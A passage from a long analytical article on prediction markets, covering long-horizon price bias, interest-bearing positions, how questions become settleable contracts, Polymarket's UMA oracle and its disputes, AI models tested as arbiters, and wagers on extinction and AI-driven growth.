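| Weather | 0.69 | 0.97 | 1.20 | 1.20 | 1.37 |
| Entertainment | 0.81 | 0.84 | 1.07 | 1.11 | 0.96 |

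With a slope of 1.83, a political contract priced at 70 cents a week before it settles corresponds to a probability of about 83%.

Sports markets seem to fit the theory best. Their prices are fairly accurate in the last week before the event and much too close to 50% when it is more than a month away. But the size of this error is again hard to explain by interest alone. With a slope of 1.74, a price of 70 cents corresponds to a probability of 81%. At 4% interest a year, that discount would make sense only if the payout were nearly four years away.

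Politics is a clear exception. Its prices are too close to 50% even a day or two before the result, when holding a contract until it settles costs almost nothing. The bias also appears on Polymarket. The study suggests that committed partisans on both sides keep prices near the middle. On Kalshi, the bias is stronger in larger trades, with a slope of 1.74 for political trades of more than 100 contracts and 1.19 for trades of a single contract. The difference on Polymarket is smaller and may be due to chance.

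A bias can also grow with distance from the event even when hardly any money is tied up. Qiu and Qiu (2026), in *Time-Varying Favorite-Longshot Bias in Polymarket Weather Markets*, studied contracts on a city's highest temperature on a given day. They found that longshots were overpriced mainly further from resolution, and favorites became overpriced in the last twelve hours. Opportunity cost can't explain patterns over such short periods.

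*Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* leaves out trades below 5 cents and above 95, so it can't show whether a price of 2 cents means a 2% chance. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe include the cheapest contracts, and their results show how hard it is to check very small probabilities. Traders who bought at under 10 cents on Polymarket lost 19 cents per dollar overall. But the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 47 cents to a gain of 8, despite 100 million such purchases, because spending was concentrated in a few groups of related contracts. When every group counts equally, the buyers gained 4%. They lost 46% in politics, while sports showed no clear bias. Heavy trading didn't remove the losses. When markets are compared by the amount of earlier trading, longshot buyers lost most, about 29%, in those with the most.

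### Bias or plain difficulty

Forecasts of distant events would score worse than forecasts of near ones even if nobody had to tie up money. A perfectly calibrated forecaster might give a candidate a 60% chance a year ahead and a 95% chance the day before the vote. The expected Brier score is 0.24 for the first forecast and 0.05 for the second. The difference comes from how much the forecaster can know at each point, and paying traders would not remove all of it.

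Gebele and Matthes studied Polymarket contracts that ran for at least two weeks and in which one side had stayed at 90 cents or more for seven days in a row. The Brier score was worse more than 180 days out (0.107) than in the last 30 days (0.032). But at the longer distance, the average squared gap between prices and actual frequencies was only 0.005. Adjusting prices for the cost of waiting reduced that gap by 20% but improved the Brier score by just 0.6%. Most of the loss of accuracy in these markets therefore came from ordinary uncertainty.

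The bias still matters to anyone who reads a single price as a probability. Gebele and Matthes found that, among contracts priced at 90 cents or more, the gap between the price and the eventual payout grew by about 1.7 cents for every 100 days of waiting. To estimate how much of this growth was due to opportunity cost, they looked at the highest prices that near-certain contracts reached at each waiting time, assuming that traders had almost no doubt about the outcomes. These prices implied average returns of between 3.1% and 6.9% a year, depending on how strictly they picked the contracts. Adjusting for these returns removed between 48% and 88% of the growth in the gap.

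The 48% is the safer figure because the less strict selections leave more room for real doubt about "near-certain" contracts, which would make the cost of waiting look larger than it is. So waiting seems to explain about half or more of the discount on distant, near-certain contracts. For prices nearer the middle, results from Intrade and Kalshi's political markets suggest that other causes matter more.

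### Paying interest on open bets

The obvious remedy is to pay traders interest while they wait. Kalshi began paying interest on open positions in October 2024 and Polymarket in September 2025, according to Maresca's *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (2026). In early 2026, Kalshi paid 3.25% and Polymarket 4%. Polymarket pays only on selected long-dated political markets. It records the value of each user's positions every hour and pays daily from its own funds, according to *Bootstrapping Liquidity in BTC-Denominated Prediction Markets* (2025).

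If the interest matches what a trader could earn elsewhere, the range of prices at which they stay out disappears. But many people would otherwise own shares, and for a trader who expects those to return 10% a year, the range over five years is 38 cents wide without interest. At 4% interest it is still about 27 cents wide, assuming that the contract's price stays the same and the trader reinvests the interest in shares. Interest is also paid on the position's current value, not its purchase price. If someone buys 1,000 contracts at 50 cents and the price falls to 25 cents, they earn interest on $250.

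Intrade paid bank interest only on balances above $20,000, and Page and Clemen still found a larger bias in markets on distant events. They conclude that either small traders needed interest too or the rate was too low.

Maresca tested the policy with simulated traders, because no market with a horizon of more than a year and a half had both opened and settled since the platforms began paying. Each market had ten traders, all run by OpenAI's language model GPT-5.2. Each trader started with $10,000 and was told to have a medium or high tolerance for risk. The true probability of the event was either 5% or 95%. The traders didn't know which, but each saw 200 random draws made with that probability. They traded for ten rounds and then divided their remaining cash between a safe investment and a risky one.

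The event was four days away in half of the markets and two years away in the other half. Over two years, the safe investment paid 8% and the risky one an expected 20%. At each distance, half of the markets paid interest on open positions at the safe investment's rate. Maresca ran each of the four combinations 100 times.

| Average at the end of trading | 4 days, no interest | 2 years, no interest | 2 years, with interest |
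|---|---|---|---|
| Gap between price and true probability | 2.0 points | 2.8 points | 2.1 points |
| Share of wealth in the market | 75% | 17% | 62% |
| Gap between best bid and best ask | 1.3 cents | 2.7 cents | 2.3 cents |

The longer wait added 0.72 percentage points to the error, and interest removed 83% of that increase. Interest had a much larger effect on participation, raising the share of wealth in the market from 17% to 62%. It hardly narrowed the gap between bid and ask.

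The 83% is a rough estimate, with a margin of error that ranges from a small part of the increase to more than all of it. The result also depends on which price Maresca uses. With the midpoint between bid and ask instead of the last trade, the longer wait adds only 0.40 points to the final error, which is not statistically significant.

Maresca contrasts the 0.72 points with biases of 4.7 to 10.9 points attributed to Page and Clemen's markets with more than 100 days to run, and suggests that earlier work overstated the problem. But the figures aren't directly comparable. Maresca measured errors when the true probability was 5% or 95%, whereas the Intrade figures are for prices of 20 and 80 cents. The gaps that Page and Clemen report for those prices, 4.7 and 7.4 points, combine all time horizons. The simulation also holds information constant, which isn't possible with Page and Clemen's data.

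The main strength of simulated traders is the control they give. Maresca could change only the length of the wait and knew the true probability, which nobody knows for a real election. Maresca's extension of Antweiler's model to the same set-up is a fairer benchmark for the result, and it predicts a bias of about 6 points.

The difference between 6 points and 0.72 could mean that the true effect is small, or that the simulated traders gave too little weight to their alternatives. Maresca argues that the effect is probably small, because language models tend to behave more rationally than people and so should respond more strongly to opportunity cost. The prices seem to fit the second explanation better. When a safe investment pays 8%, a trader who believes the event is 5% likely should refuse to bet against it unless Yes costs more than 12 cents. Even a trader who is certain it won't happen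 should hold out for 7.4 cents. In the two-year markets without interest, final prices were on average within 2.8 points of the truth, so many of the simulated traders must have accepted bets that were worse than the safe investment. If they gave too little weight to their alternatives, the small bias is weak evidence about people who give them full weight.

The simulation also left out much of what happens on a real exchange. All the trading took place before the wait began, so nobody could sell halfway through. The instructions told every trader what the alternatives paid, and there were no gamblers. Maresca had dropped traders with a low tolerance for risk after they mostly stayed out in trial runs. The results are good evidence that interest can bring back traders who compare returns, but weak evidence about how far off real long-term prices are.

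### What has happened since, and what else might work

There is little field data so far on whether paying interest to traders helps. Gebele and Matthes found that near-certain contracts stay closer to a dollar on Kalshi than on Polymarket at most lengths of time before resolution, as one would expect if interest helps, but the two platforms also differ in their users, fees and subjects. On Polymarket, they saw no clear change after the 4% interest payments began, partly because the near-certain contracts in their data had by then shifted toward ones that resolve sooner. Famous questions can attract money years ahead, as the heavy betting on the 2028 presidential race shows, but nobody has shown how much of that money is due to interest payments.

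Gebele and Matthes also warn that paying interest on selected markets could backfire. A trader can buy both Yes and No in a market that pays 4% and collect the interest whatever the outcome. This adds money to the market but no information about the event. The interest also gives traders a nearly safe 4% return on the same platform, so they may demand a better return before betting in markets that pay no interest.

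Antweiler proposed that the exchange go further than paying bank interest and invest traders' cash in a diversified portfolio, with returns that suit each trader's attitude to risk. People who would otherwise own shares would then give up little return by betting. *Bootstrapping Liquidity in BTC-Denominated Prediction Markets* applies similar reasoning to people who hold Bitcoin. If they expect Bitcoin to rise 10% in a year, swapping it for a one-year bet in dollars makes sense only if the bet's expected gain is more than 10%.

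If stakes are held in shares and the contract also pays out in shares, its price can differ from the event's probability when the event affects the shares' value. Suppose a share in a fund is worth $100 today, and there is a 20% chance of a recession. The share will be worth $60 if there is a recession and $110 if there isn't. A contract that pays one share in a recession is then worth 0.2 × $60 = $12, or 12% of a share today. Anyone who read that price as a probability would put the chance of a recession at 12% instead of 20%.

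Another Polymarket remedy, for questions with several possible answers, is to release part of the stake early. In a race between A, B and C, someone who holds No on A and No on B will receive one dollar if A or B wins and two dollars if C wins. That is the same as holding one dollar in cash and Yes on C. Polymarket lets the trader make this exchange at once, so only the money in the bet on C stays tied up until the race is decided. The more candidates there are, the more cash the trader gets back. If waiting would normally push a near-certain No down to 96 cents, the average price of No on the seven likely losers in an eight-way race should be about 99.4 cents. Gebele and Matthes found that prices in such markets were closer to a dollar, especially when there were many possible answers.

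Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe found no matching benefit for people who buy longshots. Across Polymarket, these buyers lost 26 cents per dollar in events where traders can free up cash this way and 10 cents in events where they can't. If tied-up money were the main reason longshots are overpriced, losses should have been smaller in the first group. The two groups contain different events, though, and races with many candidates may attract more people who like longshots. Still, the result suggests that making it cheaper to wait won't by itself make the prices of unlikely outcomes reliable. The exchange also doesn't help with a single yes-or-no question, such as whether a treaty will still be in force in 2050.

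## Turning a question into a contract that can be settled

Many of the questions people most want answered are vaguer than whether a treaty is still in force, which an observer can check. Someone first has to operationalise them, which means replacing each one with a question that an observer could settle. The new question is easier to bet on, but it is not quite the one people wanted answered.

### Four choices and what each one costs

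A bet on whether AI will match human experts could not be settled as worded, because two honest people could look at the same systems and disagree. To turn the question into an event contract, an author has to choose an indicator, a threshold, a source and a date. The table shows these choices for an invented example.

| Choice | The question now | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | Will AI match human experts? | Nothing, but nobody can settle it |
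| Indicator | Will graders who don't know which is which prefer AI's work to that of professionals on a fixed set of office tasks? | Surgery, laboratory work, projects that take months |
| Threshold | Will they prefer it on at least half of the tasks? | Whether AI fails badly on the other half |
| Source | Will the test's own website show that result? | Systems that the website never lists |
| Date | Will it do so by December 31, 2027? | Whether a system that misses the deadline misses it by a week or by 20 years |

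Someone without expertise could quickly settle the contract in the last row. But it could resolve No even after AI has matched experts, if the test's makers run out of money. It could also resolve Yes too early, if a company trains its system on the test's tasks.

A reader can try to work back from the contract to the original question. Let p be the probability that AI really matches experts by the deadline. Suppose the contract has a chance h of resolving Yes if AI does match them, and a chance f of resolving Yes if it doesn't. The contract's probability is then c = hp + f(1 − p), so

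p = (c − f) / (h − f).

If h is 0.9 and f is 0.3, a price of 60 cents implies that p is 50%. The same price implies 62.5% if f is 0.1, and only 25% if f is 0.5. The reader can get c from the market price but has to guess h and f.

Kalshi's weekly contracts on which AI is best are very easy to settle because they use the rankings on Arena, a website where people vote on which AI model gives the better answer. Schwarz objects in Asterisk that AI experts don't regard this voting as a credible measure, and that a week is too short to matter to anyone choosing a supplier or a regulation. The contracts also compare AI models only with each other, so they don't measure whether AI is far behind human experts or far ahead of them.

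Metaculus, a forecasting site without real-money trading, tried to stay closer to the broad question. In 2020 it asked when someone would announce the first general AI system, and it required a single system to pass four tests. The system had to pass as human in a two-hour conversation with judges trying to expose it as a machine, assemble a complicated model car from instructions, do well in every subject of a large exam, and solve 90% of a set of interview-style programming problems. These tests cover far more of what people mean by general AI, but the answer depends on the test a system passes last. If robots are slow to learn to build model cars, the question stays open however well AI does at everything else. Somebody also has to run the tests, and judges can disagree about how hard the conversation should be.

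When a contract names a source to settle it, traders can end up betting on what the source reports instead of on the event itself. A Polymarket contract asks about activity in the wallets of Satoshi Nakamoto, the unknown inventor of Bitcoin. Nobody can say for certain which wallets those are, so the contract relies on labels from Arkham, a company that analyses blockchains. According to EconoTimes' *Polymarket Puts Bitcoin (BTC) Contract on Satoshi Wallets Into Final Review* (2026), a transaction stops counting if Arkham removes the label. Traders have still challenged two proposals to settle the contract as Yes. Relying on one source also gives traders a reason to put pressure on it.

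If the rule instead keeps the reader's own words, traders may disagree about whether it has been met. Dina (2026), in *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree*, describes a contract that required a "permanent" peace deal. Most readers would want to know about a permanent deal, but when the parties reached an interim agreement in June 2026, traders could not agree on whether it qualified.

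### What a deadline does to a question

Polymarket often lists the same question with a series of deadlines. In *Whether Is Not When*, Fan, Sun and Zhao call this a deadline ladder. For a US strike on Iran, the ladder had 63 deadlines between January 11 and December 31, 2026. The strike came on February 28. A week earlier, the contract for that date traded at 20 cents, the one for March 31 at 63 cents and the one for December 31 at 75 cents. If these prices are probabilities, traders saw the following chances:

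- 20% for a strike by February 28
- 43% for a first strike in March
- 12% for a first strike between April and December
- 25% for no strike that year

Traders thought a strike was likely but expected it after the February contract's deadline, so that contract's price alone would have suggested they thought a strike was unlikely. Of the 18 contracts then open that went on to resolve Yes, only 8 cost more than 50 cents. Traders had also erred in the other direction in mid-January, when the contract for a strike by January 31 reached 78 cents. It resolved No.

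Fan, Sun and Zhao then looked at 208 geopolitical events that had no fixed date, such as strikes, ceasefires and phone calls between leaders. They used an AI agent to find the first web report of each one. A day before that report, 193 of the events had a contract trading, and for 109 of those (56%) the most heavily traded contract that later paid out cost at least 50 cents. The same was true of all 51 central-bank interest-rate decisions they used for comparison. A week ahead, the shares were 43% for the geopolitical events and 98% for the rate decisions. The median price the day before was 97 cents for talks, meetings and calls, but only 32 cents for military strikes and for ceasefires.

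The 56% does not show that the prices were wrong, because all 208 events happened. If traders correctly give ten possible strikes a 30% chance each and three of them happen, all three count as misses on this measure. Central banks also announce their meeting dates long in advance, so traders only have to predict the decision. The comparison shows that prices give much less warning of unscheduled events, but another forecaster might not have done better.

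To find out how much prices reveal about timing, the study splits each price in two. The price of the last deadline, π, is the probability that the event happens at all within the ladder. An earlier price divided by π is the probability that the event happens by the earlier date, if it happens. For February 28, this gives 0.20 = 0.75 × 0.267. The study grades forecasts by the base-2 logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened, so a perfect forecast scores zero. This is a proper scoring rule, meaning that forecasters expect their best score by reporting what they believe. It also turns the product into a sum:

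log₂ 0.20 = log₂ 0.75 + log₂ 0.267, or −2.32 = −0.42 − 1.91 (with rounding).

With only the three deadlines above, traders would have lost 0.42 bits for doubting that a strike would happen and 1.91 bits for expecting it to happen later than it did.

Fan, Sun and Zhao applied this to 12,573 daily readings from 282 ladders on geopolitical events. Prices predicted whether the event would happen 0.25 bits per reading better than a forecast based on how often such events happen. They predicted when it would happen only 0.04 bits better than a forecast that assumed the same chance every day. About one eighth of the information in prices therefore concerned timing, but the margin of error for the timing gain includes zero, so the true share could be zero. The share is low partly because the timing score is zero whenever the event never happens, as in two-thirds of the readings. In the remaining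 third, the timing gain was 0.11 bits.

Combining the prices for all the deadlines gives a better forecast for the next seven days than using only the nearest contract that covers them. That contract usually runs past the week, so its price includes the chance that the event happens later. Used as a forecast for the week, its price had a Brier score of 0.062, while a probability worked out from all the deadlines scored 0.033. Always answering 3.9%, the share of readings that came within a week of the event, would have scored about 0.038. The combined forecast was only slightly better than that constant guess, and the nearest contract's price was worse.

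The same problem affects the AI contract in the table. If it costs 20 cents, traders may think AI will never match experts on those tasks, or they may expect it to do so in the spring of 2028. Contracts with later deadlines would help distinguish these views, although the cost of waiting distorts their prices.

### How Polymarket's oracle works

Once the deadline passes or the event happens, somebody has to declare the outcome. On Kalshi, an internal team checks the listed sources and a committee reviews unclear cases. Polymarket settles its bets on whether a price will go up or down automatically, from a data feed. For most other questions it uses UMA, a blockchain system that accepts any answer nobody challenges. Polymarket's documentation describes these steps:

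1. A proposer states the outcome and posts a bond, typically $750. Anyone who proposes a wrong answer, or proposes too early, loses the bond.
2. For two hours, anyone can challenge the proposal by posting the same amount. If nobody does, the outcome stands and the proposer gets the bond back with a reward.
3. The first challenge starts a new round, with a new proposal and another chance to object.
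4. A second challenge sends the question to the people who hold UMA's cryptocurrency tokens. They have 24 to 48 hours to debate it and submit evidence on the chat service Discord.
5. The token holders vote, which takes about another 48 hours. Someone with more tokens has more votes.

An undisputed contract settles about two hours after someone proposes an outcome, and a dispute that goes through every stage takes four to six days. According to the documentation, anyone can propose an outcome, but The Block's *UMA’s oracle update to limit Polymarket resolution proposals to whitelisted parties* describes a change that restricts this to approved proposers. Nechepurenko (2026), in *Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I*, notes that the newer software allows either arrangement for each request, so neither description necessarily applies to every contract.

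The $750 bond deters frivolous challenges in a small market but does little to deter them in a big one. Suppose a trader holds 10,000 Yes contracts that will be worthless if a proposed No resolution stands, and losing a challenge costs the whole bond. Challenging is worthwhile if the chance of overturning the proposal is above 750 / 10,750, or about 7%. With a million contracts, a chance of less than 0.1% is enough.

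The vote also gives voters an incentive to match each other. Kota (2026) explains in *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* that voters commit to their answers in secret and that UMA takes tokens from those who vote incorrectly. A vote counts as correct only if it matches the result, so each voter does best by predicting what the others will say. That answer is the truth only if voters all expect each other to tell it.

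Finance Magnates' *Polymarket’s Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions* describes a Wall Street Journal analysis of blockchain data that linked at least 60% of active UMA voters to Polymarket accounts. The analysis also found that at least one voter had money on the outcome in about one in five disputes, and that the ten largest wallets held more than half of the voting power in most disputes. The system does not require voters to abstain when they have a stake, though these findings do not show that voters have decided cases dishonestly.

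### Which contracts end in dispute

Disputes are rare. Traders challenged the outcomes of 1,634 (0.31%) of the 529,408 Polymarket contracts whose dispute history Mahrous and Di Pietro could see. The disputed contracts accounted for 8.6% of trading in this group, which is a fairer comparison than their 5.8% share of trading in the full data set. Large markets may attract more disputes because a fixed bond is small compared with the winnings, or because the most popular questions are often about politics and war, where the facts are hard to establish.

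Nechepurenko found 1,604 disputes among 159,447 proposals, or about 1%. Nechepurenko covered fewer contracts and counted proposals instead, so the two rates aren't directly comparable. Token holders decided 230 contracts by vote in April 2026, up from 79 six months earlier, according to Outlook Money.

The kind of source a contract relies on makes a large difference:

| How the contract settles | Contracts | Share disputed |
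|---|---|---|
| Price feed on a blockchain | 3,907 | 0.08% |
| Sports official | 212,163 | 0.15% |
| Financial data feed | 13,128 | 0.26% |
| The contract's own description | 126,708 | 0.66% |
| No identifiable source | 12,746 | 1.01% |
| Entertainment references, such as box-office trackers | 475 | 3.79% |

The last figure is based on only 18 disputes. The rest of the table fits the trade-off between precision and meaning, since a price feed can settle a bet without anyone's judgment, but only if the bet is about prices.

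Contracts on different subjects use different sources, so Mahrous and Di Pietro also compared each disputed contract with up to four undisputed ones on the same topic, from the same quarter and with the same type of source. Each extra grade level of reading difficulty in the rules was associated with 23% higher odds of a dispute. If that holds across the range, rules written five grades higher have about 2.8 times the odds. Simpler wording might not prevent disputes, though, because complicated events need complicated rules and may themselves cause disputes.

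Similarly, they found that contracts with any clause for special cases, such as a postponement or a tie, had 3.8 times the odds of a dispute compared with contracts without one. Among contracts with such clauses, those that covered more cases had lower odds. Mahrous and Di Pietro suggest that contract writers add these clauses when they expect trouble, and that thorough clauses then help prevent disputes.

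Even with all this information, it is hard to predict which contracts will be disputed. If Polymarket checked the 5% of new contracts with the highest risk under the model, it would catch 27% of disputes, but about 98% of the contracts it checked would never have been disputed.

### A suit and 32 bitcoins

In 2025, a Polymarket contract asked whether the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, would appear in public in a suit between May 22 and June 30. Traders bet more than $200 million on it. *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (Wen, Zhou and Huang, 2026) describes the dispute that followed. Zelenskyy came to a NATO summit in a dark jacket, a shirt and trousers. Some traders called this a suit, while others said it wasn't one because the pieces didn't match or there was no tie. Traders proposed and challenged both Yes and No, and UMA token holders then voted for No. Some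 of the losers alleged manipulation, which a co-founder of UMA denied.

Everyone could see what Zelenskyy was wearing, so they disagreed only about what "suit" meant. The rule could have defined the word, but any definition would have replaced its ordinary meaning with something like a list of required jacket features.

The dispute over Strategy, a company that holds a huge stock of bitcoin, was different. Polymarket ran a series of contracts on whether Strategy would sell any bitcoin by a given date. Orrery's *MicroStrategy sells any Bitcoin by June 30, 2026?* reproduces the rule for the June contract, which would resolve Yes if the company "sells any of its Bitcoin" by 11:59 p.m. on the date in the title. The rule listed the company's own information and blockchain data as the main sources, and also allowed credible reporting.

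On June 1, Strategy disclosed in a regulatory filing that it had sold 32 bitcoins between May 26 and May 31 for about $2.5 million, its first sale since 2022. Traders had bet $301 million on Polymarket's contract on whether the company would sell by May 31. According to the fullest account, by the crypto investment firm Galaxy (2026), the price of Yes jumped from 10 cents to about 80 after the disclosure, and one trader bought about 700,000 contracts at around 76 cents. At 1 p.m., Polymarket added a note to the rules: "Confirmation achieved outside of the market's time frame does not qualify." The price of Yes fell below one cent within seconds.

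Someone proposed No as the outcome, and a trader challenged it. A second proposal of No was also challenged, and the question went to a vote of the token holders. The Block's *Polymarket's UMA vote upholds 'No' outcome on Strategy bitcoin sale market* (2026) reports that 98.6% of the voting power went to No. The contracts for June 30 and December 31 resolved Yes without a dispute.

The argument for Yes is that the outcome depended on when Strategy sold, and the company's own filing showed when it did. The argument for No is that nobody could have settled the contract as Yes at the deadline, and a market can't stay open indefinitely in case a sale comes to light. Galaxy calls the note a retroactive change to the rules. It had money at stake because it held Yes contracts, but its reading fits the original text better, because that text set a deadline for the sale and none for the evidence.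 One more sentence in the original rules could have settled the question either way, for example by counting any sale that the company disclosed within 30 days.

The near-unanimous vote is weak evidence of which side was right because, according to Galaxy, token holders treat Polymarket's notes as binding and have never overruled one. Nechepurenko counted 1,549 such official clarifications in a set of 185,550 contracts.

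In the minutes after the filing, Yes cost only about 80 cents, even though there was no doubt that Strategy had sold. The remaining 20 cents probably reflected the risk that the oracle would resolve the contract to No. The price of Yes in an event contract measures the probability that it will resolve to Yes, which differs from the probability of the event when the rule leaves room for argument.

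### AI models as arbiters

Wen, Zhou and Huang tested whether AI models could replace the token holders' vote. They gave five models the rules of 259 disputed Polymarket contracts that had since resolved, along with web search, and told them to use only information from before the vote. Each model answered three times, and its majority answer counted. The best model, DeepSeek V3.1, agreed with UMA on 232 contracts, or 89.6%. Two others were within two percentage points of that, and the worst agreed on 71.4%.

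These figures measure agreement with the token holders, whose judgment is in question. A model that gave the right answer when the vote was wrong would be marked wrong. The models may also have seen later reports of the outcome, since the only safeguard was an instruction not to use them.

The models were much worse at predicting disputes. Given only the rules of 549 disputed and 549 undisputed contracts, the best of four models sorted 57% correctly, when guessing would get half right. Wen and colleagues conclude that the quality of the wording isn't decisive, and that disputes come mainly from incomplete evidence and conflicting reports. This is compatible with the link that Mahrous and Di Pietro found between difficult wording and disputes, because a difference in odds can be clear across half a million contracts but help little in predicting whether any one of them will be disputed.

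Kota tried panels of three models on 1,189 Kalshi questions, most of them routine, and gave all three models the same search results. A vote weighted by the models' confidence was right 83.4% of the time, only a percentage point better than the best single model. The models tended to make the same mistakes, so combining them helped little. Letting them debate lowered accuracy to about 76%, because models that had been right switched to the answers of models that were confidently wrong. Accuracy was above 92% in sports and finance but below 67% on cryptocurrency and companies.

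Both tests used models from 2025 or earlier. Current models would probably do better, at least where the evidence is available, but they still could not settle a question like Strategy's from the original rule alone, because the rule did not specify when the evidence had to appear.

Kota's most useful result is that when all three models agreed with high confidence, as they did on 47% of the questions, they were right 97.9% of the time. Kota proposes settling those questions automatically and sending the rest to people. On his figures, about 12 of the roughly 560 contracts settled this way would still be settled wrongly, so traders would need a way to challenge automatic settlements too.

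## Events that make winnings worthless and questions with no observable answer

A contract with a clear rule and an honest oracle can still trade far from the event's probability. Traders care about what their winnings will buy, and some events change how much money can buy.

### When the event changes what a dollar is worth

Suppose a dollar will be worth u₁ to a trader if the event happens and u₀ if it doesn't. The trader puts the probability at p and buys a Yes contract for π dollars. If the event happens, the trader gains 1 − π dollars, each worth u₁. If it doesn't, the trader loses π dollars, each worth u₀. The bet breaks even when p·u₁·(1 − π) = (1 − p)·u₀·π, so the price is

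π = p·u₁ / (p·u₁ + (1 − p)·u₀).

When a contract pays $1 if an event happens, its price equals the event's probability if a dollar is worth the same whether or not the event happens. If the event has a 10% chance and would make a dollar worth a tenth as much, the price is 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.9), or about 1 cent. After human extinction a dollar would be worth nothing, so the price of a contract on extinction is zero whether the probability is 1% or 90%.

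Anyone who wants to recover the probability from the price has to know the ratio of u₁ to u₀. A Yes price of 1 cent is compatible with all of these:

| Value of a dollar after the event, compared with its value otherwise | Probability implied by a price of 1 cent |
|---|---|
| Twice as much | 0.5% |
| The same | 1% |
| Half | 2% |
| A tenth | 9% |
| A hundredth | 50% |

A nuclear war could belong in almost any row, depending on its aftermath. After a limited exchange on another continent, banks and courts might still work, and people who had lost their savings might value a dollar more than before. After a full-scale war, a winner might never be paid, and u₁ has to include that risk. Two traders who agree on the chance of war but expect different aftermaths will offer different prices, and an outsider can't tell whether they disagree about the chance of war or about what would follow it.

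Currency collapse is easier to deal with. A contract on whether the dollar will lose nine-tenths of its purchasing power matches the 1-cent example if it pays in dollars. The exchange could avoid this problem by paying in another currency or adjusting the payout for inflation.

The currency a bet pays in can also push its price up. In 2018 the biggest market on Augur, where bets were in the cryptocurrency ether, was on whether ether would end the year above $500. With ether at $480, Yes traded at 74%. Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out that a winning Yes would pay in ether just when ether was valuable, and guessed that ether might be worth three times as much in the outcomes above $500 as in those below. At that ratio, an even chance gives a price of 75%, so the 74% price did not necessarily mean that traders thought a rise above $500 was likely.

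Very rapid growth from AI would reduce the value of winnings because the winners would already be rich. Under the log utility that Wolfers and Zitzewitz assume, a dollar is worth a tenth as much to someone ten times richer. A bet that five people agreed on in August 2026 has this problem. According to *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), three of them win if inflation-adjusted US output per person rises at least 15% above its previous peak within a year, at any time up to the end of 2033. They staked $60,000 against $240,000 from the two doubters. In the written terms, these 4-to-1 odds are treated as a 20% probability.

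The parties adjust the stakes for consumer prices, which protects the winners from inflation but doesn't account for winnings mattering less to people who are already richer. If fast growth would make those betting on it three times as rich as they would otherwise be, they break even only if its probability is 43%. If it would make them just 15% richer, they break even at 22%. Nobody locks up any money, so waiting for the result costs them nothing. The bet relies on reputation instead, which works for a few public figures but not for strangers on an exchange.

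### Betting on the end of the world

Changing the currency doesn't help with extinction, because no payout is worth anything when everyone is dead. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) explains why this prevents any ordinary event contract from pricing the risk of extinction. If all payoffs are worthless in some outcome, the price ratio of two assets that pay on the same date depends only on the other outcomes. An event contract's price is the ratio between the value of a dollar paid only if the event happens and the value of a dollar paid on the same day regardless.

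The prices of ordinary contracts are therefore probabilities conditional on humanity's survival. Some rules make this condition explicit. One example is the Manifold question *If most of the economy becomes automated without us all dying*. Users of the site, which is known for play-money betting, bet on whether Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who expects advanced AI to kill everyone, would then admit he was wrong. The rule cancels the question if every human dies.

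People can bet on extinction if the person who doubts it pays first, because how much someone values money today over money later depends partly on how likely they think extinction is. Caplan (2017) sets out the terms of such a bet between Bryan Caplan, an economist, and Yudkowsky. Caplan paid $100 at once, and Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI that humans don't control has not ended the world before January 1, 2030. Under the terms, the world has not ended if any biological humans are still walking around on the Earth's surface. If Caplan dies, his claim passes to his heirs. If Yudkowsky dies, the debt passes to his main heir, provided that person inherits more than $200.

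Doubling money over 13 years is a return of about 5.5% a year. If Caplan could otherwise earn r a year after inflation, and Yudkowsky is sure to pay, the bet breaks even at an extinction probability of

1 − (1 + r)^13 / 2.

That is 35% if r is 2%, 17% if r is 4%, and zero if r is about 5.5%. Caplan therefore described the bet as mainly a wager that real interest rates would stay below 5.5%.

Nine years later, Caplan made a second bet on the same pattern, which he describes in *Another End-of-the-World Bet* (Caplan, 2026). He paid Greg Colbourn $250, and Colbourn will owe him $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world survives to the same date. The bet has less than four years to run, so Colbourn is in effect borrowing at about 19% a year or more. At a 2% alternative return, the bet breaks even if the probability that the world ends by that date is about 46%.

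These bets reveal less about beliefs than the arithmetic suggests. In the comments on Caplan's 2017 post, the economist Scott Sumner asked how the arrangement differed from any other loan. Another reader thought the main uncertainty was whether both sides would remember the bet and bother to settle it. Yudkowsky replied that the bet didn't necessarily reflect a strong view. Caplan had won all his previous bets, and Yudkowsky, who had just lost two, joked about using that record to help the world survive. The sums were also trivial for both men.

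Collateral is a problem for larger bets. On Kalshi, the two sides' money covers the payout from the start. If Yudkowsky had to set aside $200 to guarantee repayment, receiving $100 early would not benefit him. The bet appeals to a pessimist only if they can spend the money, and then the optimist has to trust them to repay it. An exchange for such bets would therefore be a market in unsecured loans, with borrowers who doubt they will be alive when repayment is due.

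Caplan adds that people who take the danger seriously should be borrowing heavily to enjoy their last years, and that he has never met one who claims to be. This is weak evidence about how firmly they hold the belief, because someone who sees a 40% chance of extinction also sees a 60% chance of surviving and owing the debt, and lenders limit unsecured borrowing.

Caplan also has a bet with Holden Karnofsky on whether AI will change the world economy dramatically, for good or ill. Under the terms in Caplan's *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, Karnofsky wins $5,000 if Caplan judges that one of the listed changes has plausibly happened by the end of 2044. Karnofsky can win only after the change, when the money may be worth least.

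### Interest rates as a signal about AI

Governments borrow for decades at a time, so the bond market already contains a huge trade between money now and money later. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, proposed using it to forecast AI. People who expect to be much richer in 20 years have less reason to save, and so do people who expect to be dead. In both cases borrowers have to offer higher interest. The simplest model is

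r = ρ + g / σ,

where r is the real interest rate (the rate after inflation), g is the growth of consumption, and σ measures how willing people are to shift spending between years. The term ρ is impatience, which includes the yearly risk of death. With σ = 1 and ρ = 1%, growth of 1% a year gives a rate of 2%. Growth of 30%, the threshold that Chow and colleagues use for transformative AI, gives 31%. An extinction risk of 5% a year would add about five points, and the rate alone can't distinguish the two.

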